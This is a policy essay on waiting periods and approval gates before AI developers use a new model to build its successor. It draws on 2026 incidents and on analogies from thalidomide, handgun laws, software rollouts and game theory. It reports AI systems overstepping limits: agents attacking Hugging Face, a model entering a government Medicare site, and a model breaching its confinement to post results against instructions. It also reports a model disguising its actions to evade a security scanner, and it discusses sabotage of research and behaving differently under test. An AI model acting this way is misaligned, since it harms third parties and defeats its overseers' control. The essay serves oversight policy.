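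Reviewers who can't judge severity will also raise false alarms. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending both for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration among security and technology companies. The government later lifted the controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the government had acted over concerns about jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards), and that no shared standard exists for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Without such a standard, an approver can't easily tell a reason to refuse from an ordinary defect, so someone with expertise has to rank the problems by severity.

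### The chance of catching a flaw in time

A simple model combines the length of the wait with the amount of use. Let *T* be the wait in days, and let τ be the average number of days a flaw takes to surface when the AI model is in normal use. Let *f* be the share of normal use that continues during the wait, from 0 for a model in storage to 1 for full use.

Suppose a flaw that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing on every day of full use, however long it has been there. It then surfaces at a rate of 1/τ per day in full use, or *f*/τ per day in reduced use. The chance that it stays hidden for the whole wait is exp(−*fT*/τ), so the chance of catching it is:

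*P* = 1 − exp(−*fT*/τ)

The table takes τ to be 60 days, an assumption for illustration.

| Use during the wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| Half | 11% | 39% | 53% |
| A tenth | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with full use, more than a third of flaws stay hidden after a wait as long as the average flaw takes to appear, because some take far longer. Extending the wait also brings diminishing returns. With full use, 63% of flaws appear in the first 60 days and another 15% in the next 30.

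Use and time count equally in the formula. Ninety days at a tenth of full use are equivalent to nine days at full use, so more flaws surface in a 14-day wait at full use than in a 90-day wait at a tenth of it. A flaw that takes ten times as long to surface lowers the odds of finding it as much as cutting use to a tenth does. If τ is 600 days, 14% of flaws surface during a 90-day wait at full use, and 1.5% surface at a tenth of that use.

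An approver is more likely to have grounds for refusal if a model has several serious flaws, since one is enough. With five independent flaws of the same kind, 90 days at a tenth of normal use give a 53% chance of finding at least one. But finding one flaw doesn't reveal the others, so a developer that repairs it may win approval with four still in place.

### How long the incidents of 2026 took to surface

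The formula treats a flaw as known once it has surfaced, but a reviewer can act only after the model does something wrong, the developer realises it, and the developer or somebody else tells the reviewer. In 2026 these steps were sometimes days apart and sometimes months apart.

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it could not name the company behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials in their own evidence, and on 20 July the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public the following day. A reviewer considering an OpenAI model on 17 July could have read about the attack and had no reason to connect it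 with that model.

The second case was slower at every step. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model looking up answers for an internal evaluation got into non-public parts of an Australian government site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this in August, during a review after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September.

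In a third incident, a model that OpenAI had built for very long tasks posted its results on a public website against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days after it began) | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July (5 and 10 days) |
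| Access to Medicare statistics | 18 June | By 12 August (55 days) | 24 September (98 days) |
| Long-running model's public post | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | 20 July (at least 70 days) |

OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became public within 14 days of the attack. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access within 60 days of the incident, but the Australian government learned of it only after 84 days and the public after more than 90. The public learned of the long-running model's post more than 60 days after it appeared, but perhaps within 90. An approver inside OpenAI could therefore have known of all three incidents within 60 days, while an approver who relied on public information would have known only of the Hugging Face attack.

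These comparisons make the wait look more effective than it may be, because a waiting period starts when training ends and an incident may happen late in that period. A 14-day wait that began before 6 July would have ended before OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible had existed for some time by then. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of its training to 11 June, a month before the attack.

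Later reports also give a reviewer more information than the first ones. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned limited access to internal data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, its detailed reconstruction came on 27 July, and a correction about which third parties were involved came on 30 July. OpenAI's 37-page technical report appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). After a 14-day wait, a reviewer would have known that the attack happened but little about why, whereas after 60 days she could have read the outside analysis before deciding.

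The facts of the Medicare incident were still in dispute when they became public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Albanese said it had also written files to a government server. Both sides agreed there was no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

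### Slow reporting can cost more than a short wait

The detection model can include this delay. Let τ now be the average time until an incident happens in full use, and let *L* be the number of days before the reviewer hears of it. She hears in time only about incidents in the first *T* − *L* days of the wait, so *P* becomes 1 − exp(−*f*(*T* − *L*)/τ), or zero if *L* is longer than the wait. The next table is again for full use and a τ of 60 days, with delays from the two dated OpenAI cases.

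| Time before the reviewer hears | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| 9 days (Hugging Face) | 8% | 57% | 74% |
| 55 days (Medicare, within OpenAI) | 0% | 8% | 44% |
| 84 days (Medicare, Australian government) | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A 60-day wait with a nine-day reporting delay catches more than a 90-day wait with a 55-day delay. If incidents take as long to reach the approver as the Medicare access took to reach Canberra, even a 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's 60-to-90-day range, would catch almost nothing.

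OpenAI chose some of the delay. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said the gap between finding the Medicare access and reporting it was due to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information, and that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes another case, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages, and the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

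American law does little to speed up disclosure. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face attack, perhaps the most striking AI security incident so far, seemingly wouldn't count as a reportable incident under state law in California, New York or Illinois. California requires internal-use reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but they are private and reviewed by a single science adviser in the governor's emergency office. On a three-month schedule, an incident early in the quarter could stay out of the reports until a 90-day wait was nearly over.

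We can't determine the true value of τ from the three incidents. Because they are only the ones that somebody found, they probably make flaws look quicker to surface than they are. OpenAI is now reviewing tests by its agents as far back as November 2025, so it evidently thinks it may have missed incidents for most of a year.

The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, but discoveries also come in clusters. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its records, and the search turned up the Medicare access. ITPro reports that OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour in the week before the Medicare access became public. Once one serious incident is known, the chance of finding others rises for a while. An approver who can keep the gate closed after the first incident can take into account what the search finds, while a fixed waiting period may run out before the search is finished.

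### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model is the best-documented example of limited use revealing what tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company designed it to work on its own for very long periods. In May OpenAI announced that the model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Only a limited number of OpenAI staff could use the model, and their use was monitored.

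Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached the limits of their sealed environment, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement and was told to post the results only to the company's Slack. The public benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a hole in its confinement so that it could reach GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing, and it openly stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

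OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour. The company explains that tests built for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does, and that many controls approve or block single actions, which may look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. It paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, which a different reviewer might have rated as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access.

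A person with no knowledge of machine learning could have recognized the problem, since the model had been told where to post its results and posted them elsewhere. But OpenAI's engineers had to fix it, after the company's own monitoring found it. The public also has only the company's word that the fix worked. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access, the same day that it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

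OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the new method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was evaluating on the same task. A flaw that came to light through limited use had therefore passed a piece of capability research to a competitor's model.

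Finding a faster way to train a language model is small-scale capability research, even when the purpose is to evaluate the model doing it. If Anthropic classed such a task as capability research under its rule, a new model could not attempt it during the 14 days, and a failure like this one would not appear until after the wait.

### A model in storage causes no incidents

More generally, a stricter gate prevents more harm while it is closed but leaves the approver knowing less when deciding whether to open it. The safest way to enforce a gate is to lock the new model away, but then *f* is zero and waiting reveals nothing about the model, however long it lasts.

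One reply is that people keep using the previous models, whose flaws the new one may share. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support. An internal research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, also took part, so evidence about either model was a warning about the other. The long-running model is a counterexample. Its predecessors gave up when they met a barrier, so no amount of experience with them would have revealed its persistence. An approver most needs to know about a model's new traits, and previous models are a poor guide to those, even though they are a good guide to the traits they share with it.

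Safety testing is a better source. All three incidents in the table came from OpenAI's own evaluations of mostly unreleased models, and none involved a customer. Anthropic's rule also lets alignment, safety and security staff use a new model from the first day. That should keep *f* well above zero for many kinds of flaw. Because this testing continues while the gate is closed, the gate doesn't prevent accidents caused by testing, such as those that harmed Hugging Face and the Australian government. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in commercial use. OpenAI ran the July tests with protections switched off to measure the models' full ability, and it says the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

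Testers mostly find what they have thought of looking for. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that testing must be combined with limited, monitored use. Limited use lets the developer choose a value of *f* between zero and one. In the illustration, giving a new model a tenth of its normal use for 90 days catches 14% of flaws. The true figure could be higher, because *f* should measure how much the use is likely to expose rather than how many people use the model. A few dozen engineers who give a model long, difficult tasks under close monitoring may learn more than a great many customers who ask it short questions.

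The kind of use matters as well as the amount. A model could sabotage the research behind its successor through small acts that Transformer considers very hard to catch, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. These acts would show up mainly during capability research, the one use that Anthropic's rule forbids. For that flaw, *f* is close to zero during the wait, even if the rest of the company uses the model all day. Safety staff can partly make up for this by giving the model mock research projects whose answers they already know, and an approver with little expertise could reasonably refuse approval until they had done so. But the model might behave differently if it recognised a project as a test.

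### How soon outside research appears

When the public can use a model, outsiders can respond to it within days. Anthropic gives 9 June 2026 as the date for Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that by the next day the company had withdrawn a policy that covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The White House issued its directive over jailbreaks on 12 June. Even a 14-day wait would have been long enough to learn of both problems. But two cases from one developer don't establish how long problems usually take to surface, and the objection to the hidden limits concerned the company's policy more than a flaw in the model.

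Outsiders can't work this fast on an unreleased successor. They can't jailbreak a model without access to it, and they may not know it exists. When they study an unreleased model, they do so by invitation and more slowly. METR and Redwood published their analysis of the July attack 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took about eleven weeks. Neither would have fitted into a 14-day wait, and the longer one would have fitted into 90 days only if it had started almost at once.

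Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. This makes outside research even scarcer. The pause protects the public from undiscovered flaws, but it also keeps out the customers and independent researchers who would have found some of them. The AI Futures proposal to release the most capable models before using them for research would let these outsiders look for flaws, but it would expose the public to those flaws and give criminals and rivals access too.

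Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside the companies is a compromise between the two. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access". If they were already in place when training ended, they could start on the first day of the wait and would not depend on the developer to tell them about an incident. That would both shorten *L* and raise *f*. At present, most of what an approver could learn about a new Anthropic model in its first 14 days would have to come from Anthropic.

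## Evidence from medicine, firearms and software

No approval gate on AI succession has run long enough for anyone to judge its results. But governments and companies have imposed delays in other fields for decades, and sometimes people recorded or measured the effects. In several of these cases, those enforcing the delay knew little about the danger, so the cases are a reasonable test of whether waiting helps even when reviewers lack insight.

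### Thalidomide in Washington

The German company Grünenthal developed thalidomide in 1953 and launched it in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill. It seemed so harmless that pharmacies sold it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness (Warsh, 2018). On 12 September 1960 the American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval, including glowing reports from Europe. The agency considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey, who had started work six weeks earlier.

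Kelsey later explained in an oral history for the FDA that the company could start selling the drug if the reviewers raised no objection within 60 days, or simply forgot. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she would have had to prove the drug unsafe to reject it outright, and she had no such data. But she could declare the application incomplete and list what was missing. Merrell then had to submit more material, which the reviewers could also find incomplete. The waiting period was supposed to end automatically, but it worked as an approval gate as long as the reviewers kept finding gaps.

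All three reviewers found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals tolerated large doses of thalidomide but absorbed it poorly, so it might have seemed safe only because little of it got into the body. Kelsey, who reviewed the human studies, had about thirty doctors' reports, many of which read more like testimonials than research. She asked for better evidence. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) explains that she thought Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe at that point.

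Kelsey found the first warning in late January or early February 1961, in a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. A doctor reported that patients who had taken thalidomide for some time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that was sometimes severe and possibly permanent. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the agency, had seen the letter but not mentioned it. Kelsey and her colleagues reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might well harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy, and was unwilling to do a further study, offering a warning label instead. When Murray telephoned in September to press for a deadline, Kelsey raised the possible effect on a fetus again, according to a memo reproduced in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical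 disaster* (2019).

On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey recalled being very surprised. She had wanted proof that the drug would not harm the child, but had not been thinking of missing arms and legs. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. Scientific American's *The Devil in the Details, Chapter One* recounts that thalidomide had caused thousands of babies abroad to be born with shortened or missing limbs, damaged hearts and other defects, and that many died.

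The delay in approving thalidomide worked because Kelsey could keep extending it. The news from Germany reached the FDA 444 days after Merrell applied. A 60-day wait would have ended on 11 November 1960 and a 90-day wait on 11 December, before the *British Medical Journal* had even printed the letter about nerve damage. A fixed wait as long as the one Amodei proposes for AI would have let thalidomide onto the American market almost a year before the German withdrawal.

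### How much was luck and how much expertise

Kelsey's success owed much to luck. Her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She suspected that Merrell had prepared it carelessly because approval looked certain, and a better application might have gone through within months. Merrell was also willing to print warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy, but by Kelsey's account it never quite met the agency's demands. If it had met them by the summer of 1961, the drug would probably have gone on sale with a warning label, and withdrawing an approval was a tedious process.

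But she was a well-informed reviewer, both a physician and a pharmacologist, who had earlier worked on how quinine affects embryos. While reviewing papers for the American Medical Association's journal, she and her colleagues had kept an informal list of people who submitted poor work, and at the FDA she recognised many of the same names in drug applications. Merrell's claims first struck her as "just too positive", she recalled in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Another reviewer might well have approved the drug. WETA counts only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers to handle all the country's new drug applications, and notes that they often approved drugs after poorly designed tests.

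The three reviewers needed to recognise weak evidence of safety, but they didn't need to know what thalidomide did to a fetus, or how. This qualifies the claim that reviewers at a gate can do their job with little understanding. A reviewer who can't tell a study from a testimonial will quickly approve a well-presented application. The equivalent skill in AI would be judging whether a developer's tests support its conclusions, which is easier than predicting how a model will behave but still takes training.

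The decisive evidence against thalidomide came from people who took it in other countries. Germans had been using it for about four years before anyone publicly connected it with the deformities, and even specialists in birth defects found the connection hard to accept, because doses that had no effect on the mother could harm the child. Kelsey's refusals kept most Americans from taking the drug but produced none of this evidence, which came from Europeans who had unknowingly tested it. A new frontier model has no such record of use elsewhere unless a rival has already built something similar.

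American caution could have helped the Germans find the cause sooner. A German investigator, H. Weicker, wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they too had seen more deformed babies. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in America, so the lack of cases elsewhere seemed to clear the drug, when it actually implicated the drug because most Americans had never taken it. A gate that holds back a product in one place creates a comparison group, but investigators can use it only if they know who has been exposed.

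### The pills that got past the gate

Merrell needed Kelsey's approval to sell thalidomide, but not to distribute it for trials. When she asked who had received the drug, the company named thirty or forty doctors, although more than 1,000 had it. Merrell's representatives presented the drug as virtually approved and told many of the doctors that they didn't need to bother much with records. Kelsey and her colleagues learned how widely Merrell had distributed it only after the company withdrew its application.

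Recovering the thalidomide pills took months. Merrell sent warnings to a limited number of doctors on 5 December 1961. The FDA asked for a complete list on 11 April 1962, received it on 25 April, and heard on 20 July that Merrell had finished its recall. The public learned of the danger only that summer, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The agency eventually identified about seventeen deformed children born in the United States. About half the cases came from pills handed out in the American trials and the rest from pills obtained overseas. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete, and nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused.

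These trials put patients at risk, but their doctors kept so few records that the FDA learned almost nothing. One of Merrell's investigators had delivered deformed babies, and the report did not reach Kelsey in time to matter. A gate on the public release of an AI model has a similar gap, because the developer's staff can use the model for months beforehand. Congress and the FDA closed the gap for drugs in 1962 and 1963 by requiring companies to submit safety evidence before testing a drug on people and to report alarming side effects immediately.

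### Handgun waiting periods

Thalidomide is a single case, so we can't observe what would have happened with a quicker reviewer. American handgun laws offer many cases to compare. Some states make a buyer wait, typically two to seven days, between paying for a handgun and taking it home. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) matched every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014 with official death figures. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a waiting period at some point in those years.

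Their method is called difference-in-differences. If gun homicides fall by 20% in a state after it adopts a waiting period, and fall by 5% over the same years in states that change nothing, the estimated effect of the law is roughly the gap between the two. Luca and colleagues did this for all states and years at once with the equation:

*r* = *α* + *λ* + *βW* + *γB* + *δX* + *ε*

Here *r* is the logarithm of a state's death rate in a given year, *α* captures permanent differences between states, and *λ* captures nationwide changes in that year. *W* is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if not, and *B* is the same for background checks on buyers. *X* covers factors such as poverty, income, alcohol consumption and age, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The effect of a waiting period is *β*. For gun homicides, the estimate was −0.186, or a fall of about 17%.

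They then looked at February 1994 to November 1998, when the federal Brady Act required a five-day wait to allow time for background checks. In 19 states, the Act was the only reason for a waiting period. Those states had not chosen the law in response to their own crime figures, so the comparison is more reliable. The estimate was again about 17%. The ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

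| Comparison | Change in gun homicides | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–2014, with all controls | −17% | −28% to −5% |
| The same, allowing each state its own trend | −12% | −20% to −3% |
| Brady Act period, with all controls | −17% | −27% to −5% |
| Brady Act period, without controls or background checks | −10% | −25% to +8% |

The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The estimated effect is smaller when small states count as much as large ones. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from an earlier study of the Brady Act, so the result for that period depends partly on which states are counted as having a waiting period, and when. They also acknowledge that policing, drug use and exposure to lead may have changed differently from state to state. However, non-gun homicides did not change significantly,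 and gun homicides clearly dropped only after the law took effect, which both support a causal reading.

The evidence is weaker for suicides. The main estimates show 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but the reduction practically disappears once the model includes the full controls and a separate trend for each state. Some versions also show more suicides by other means, which would cancel out the benefit.

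The study offers some support for the idea that a delay can help even if nobody uses it to examine the buyer, because the waiting period appears to help even after the model accounts for background checks. The estimate for background checks is too imprecise to show that examining buyers is useless. It is compatible with a 17% reduction in gun homicides as well as with a substantial increase.

The mechanism, however, hardly applies to AI. Luca and colleagues suggest that anger and suicidal impulses pass within days, so a buyer who has to wait may no longer want to shoot anyone when the gun arrives. Waiting does not fix a flaw in an AI model, and the commercial reasons for building its successor may grow stronger in the meantime. A company rushing to answer a rival's launch might make a calmer decision two weeks later, but the handgun study didn't test such decisions. Would-be killers also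 apparently did not switch to other weapons, whereas AI researchers waiting for a new model can use the previous one instead.

### Staged software rollouts

Kelsey's oral history also describes a trial that should have included a delay but didn't. Before she moved to South Dakota in 1952, the medical school there tested two morphine-like drugs on volunteers. The professor was in hospital, and his young assistant injected the volunteers one after another. He had reached the third, fourth or fifth when the first lost consciousness. Two volunteers died, possibly because somebody had mixed up the strengths of the solutions. If the assistant had observed the first volunteer before injecting the next, he would probably have put only one life at risk.

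Large software operators make that pause routine. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, changes its software many times a day in data centres around the world. Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described the procedure in a June 2020 article that AWS (2021) submitted to the American standards agency NIST.

A colleague on the same team first reviews the change, which is the last time a person has to approve it. Automated tests then run in environments that customers don't use. Next, the change goes live on "one box", a single machine or a small percentage of the service, which typically handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area. If nothing goes wrong, the system extends the change to the rest of that area, replacing no more than a third of the machines at a time. The rollout starts in a quiet region, where a fault would affect few customers, then moves to a busy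 one, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code, and then to larger and larger groups of regions.

Between stages the system waits for a period AWS calls "bake time", because some faults take a while to show and could otherwise spread around the world before anyone noticed. In a typical rollout, the wait is at least an hour after a one-box stage, at least half a day after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. Reaching every region takes four or five business days. Throughout, the system monitors alarms for errors, slow responses and overloaded machines. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the old version, often before the engineer on call has started to investigate.

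In most cases nobody is watching, so the procedure comes close to a delay without review, though it still depends on engineers having chosen beforehand which measurements would reveal a fault. An alarm for slow responses, for example, would not detect a model that subtly sabotaged research.

AWS measures bake time, the wait before a software change moves to the next stage of deployment, in use as well as in hours. A team can require, for instance, at least 100 requests to a particular function before the change moves on, so that a period of low traffic doesn't count as a successful trial. As in the detection model, waiting reveals nothing if the system isn't used. An AI gate could likewise require a minimum amount of monitored work from a new model in addition to a minimum number of days.

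The company also warns that if teams have too few hours in which to release changes, the changes pile up and go out together in a larger bundle, which is more likely to contain a fault. AI developers could similarly accumulate improvements while they wait, and their next model would then be a bigger step that is harder to examine.

The article is limited evidence that bake time works. It describes one company's practice and does not compare failure rates with and without the pauses. AWS submitted it while arguing that regulators should not treat cloud services like ordinary software, so the company had an interest in presenting its procedures well. AWS could also rely on reversal, because engineers can restore the old version within minutes, whereas nobody can easily remove what an AI model has contributed to its successor.

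### Outside approval of software changes

Many other companies send changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the software. This looks much more like an approval gate. The best-known evidence on these boards is unfavourable, and it comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), which surveys people who build and run software.

Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) summarised an early survey, which found that outside approval boards slowed delivery significantly and did almost nothing for stability. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported that teams with outside approval took longer to deliver a change, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure, was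 no lower. The book concluded that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested the question again and found that respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failures, but did find support for the idea that more approvals lead to larger, less frequent and riskier releases. One sentence in the report says that earlier research had found heavy approval processes to be "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which would mean they went with fewer failures. That is probably a slip, because the research it cites, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), found that change fail rates did not correlate with any specific practice.

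The figure of 2.6 is hard to interpret because DORA ranks teams partly by speed. According to *State Of Dev Ops Report*, a page on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, elite teams get a finished change to customers in under an hour, while low performers take months. An approval board that only delayed changes would therefore push teams towards the bottom of the ranking. That delay is a drawback for a software company, but it is the purpose of a gate meant to slow AI succession, so only the finding about failures counts against such a gate.

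That finding is a correlation across organisations, and boards can reduce failures yet still be correlated with more of them. Suppose 40% of one company's changes fail, so it sets up a board and the rate falls to 30%. Another company has no board and a steady rate of 20%. A survey taken afterwards would link boards with more failures, even though the board reduced them. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Banks, hospitals and government departments may also have both more boards and older, more fragile systems, regardless of whether boards work.

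The 2014 survey had more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries, but Puppet Labs conceded that the sample was not truly random. By 2019 the programme had gathered data from more than 31,000 professionals over six years, according to the abstract of that year's report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019). A larger sample makes a correlation more precise, but it can't show which variable causes the other. Luca and colleagues had a better design for showing cause because they followed the same states before and after the law changed. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and they count ordinary failures, so a board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years would barely change the figures.

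Even so, if outside approval prevented a large share of ordinary failures, repeated surveys of this size should probably have shown some sign of it. They probably haven't because software waiting for a board meeting is not running anywhere, so the wait produces no new evidence. AWS, by contrast, waits after a few customers have started using a change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that board members may be too far from the work to understand what a change implies. It recommends review by colleagues and automatic monitoring, and would keep the boards mainly to notify teams and help them coordinate.

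### When delay paid

Delaying the approval of thalidomide helped because people elsewhere had already been exposed to the drug, reports of what happened to them reached the reviewer, and she could still refuse approval when the reports arrived.

Each failure lacked at least one of these three conditions. A change advisory board lacks exposure if it holds the software back until it decides. The thousand American doctors had patients taking thalidomide but kept too few records for a warning to reach Washington. A fixed 60-day wait would have ended Kelsey's power to refuse approval long before the news arrived from Germany. AWS's procedure meets all three conditions with very little human judgement: a small share of customers use the new code, alarms report faults, and the system stops the rollout.

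Handgun waiting periods can work without any of the three because the buyer's anger may pass by itself. That exception doesn't support AI gates, since there is no reason to expect a dangerous model to become safer during a two-week wait.

Anthropic's 14-day rule provides some exposure and reporting inside the company. It does least to provide a power to refuse, since only Anthropic can extend the wait.

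## How a fixed decision point helps rivals and governments coordinate

An AI developer that delays a model on its own may fall behind, because no law requires its rivals to seek approval too. The same law bound all drug companies, so Frances Kelsey at the FDA could keep thalidomide off the American market without help from Merrell's competitors. An approval gate could ease this problem for AI in two ways. If everyone knows when a decision is due, rivals and governments can prepare for the same date. If outsiders can see that one developer is waiting, another can agree to wait for as long as the first one does.

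### A date that everyone knows

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the value of an obvious meeting point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better than one o'clock, but people expect others to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

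AI companies especially need focal points because they can't negotiate freely. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei concedes some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a proposal by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond for a consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, which would run a protocol for coordinated delays. If a statute set the date, each company could comply without talking to the others.

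A wait that begins when training ends is a poor focal point for coordination, because only the developer knows when training ended. Suppose two developers each finish a model every 45 days, on unrelated schedules, and each waits 14 days. Each is waiting 31% of the time, but both are waiting at once only about 10% of the time. With 60-day waits, both would always have at least one model waiting, but their decisions would still fall on different days. Governments could prepare for those days only if developers had to announce when each wait began.

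Hammond argues that slow human work used to leave gaps between models that gave researchers and society time to catch up, and he wants to create such gaps deliberately. He cites a simple regression on release dates that predicts a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubts that daily releases make sense. At anything near that rate, nobody outside the company could prepare for each decision separately.

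### Two developers deciding whether to wait

Two developers, A and B, have each finished a new model and must decide whether to wait before using it to build the next. Two is a reasonable number because, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first and B's second in each cell.

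| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A proceeds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer prefers to wait if the other waits (a payoff of 4 against 3) and to proceed if the other proceeds (2 against 0). Both would rather wait together than race, but each does worst by waiting alone.

Suppose developers A and B decide at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from proceeding. A should wait only if 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two thirds. If each developer thinks the other is only 60% likely to wait, both will proceed, even though both want a joint wait.

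Now suppose A decides first and B sees the choice. B does best by doing the same as A, so A gets 4 by waiting and 2 by proceeding. A therefore waits, which requires understanding B's interests but not trusting B's intentions.

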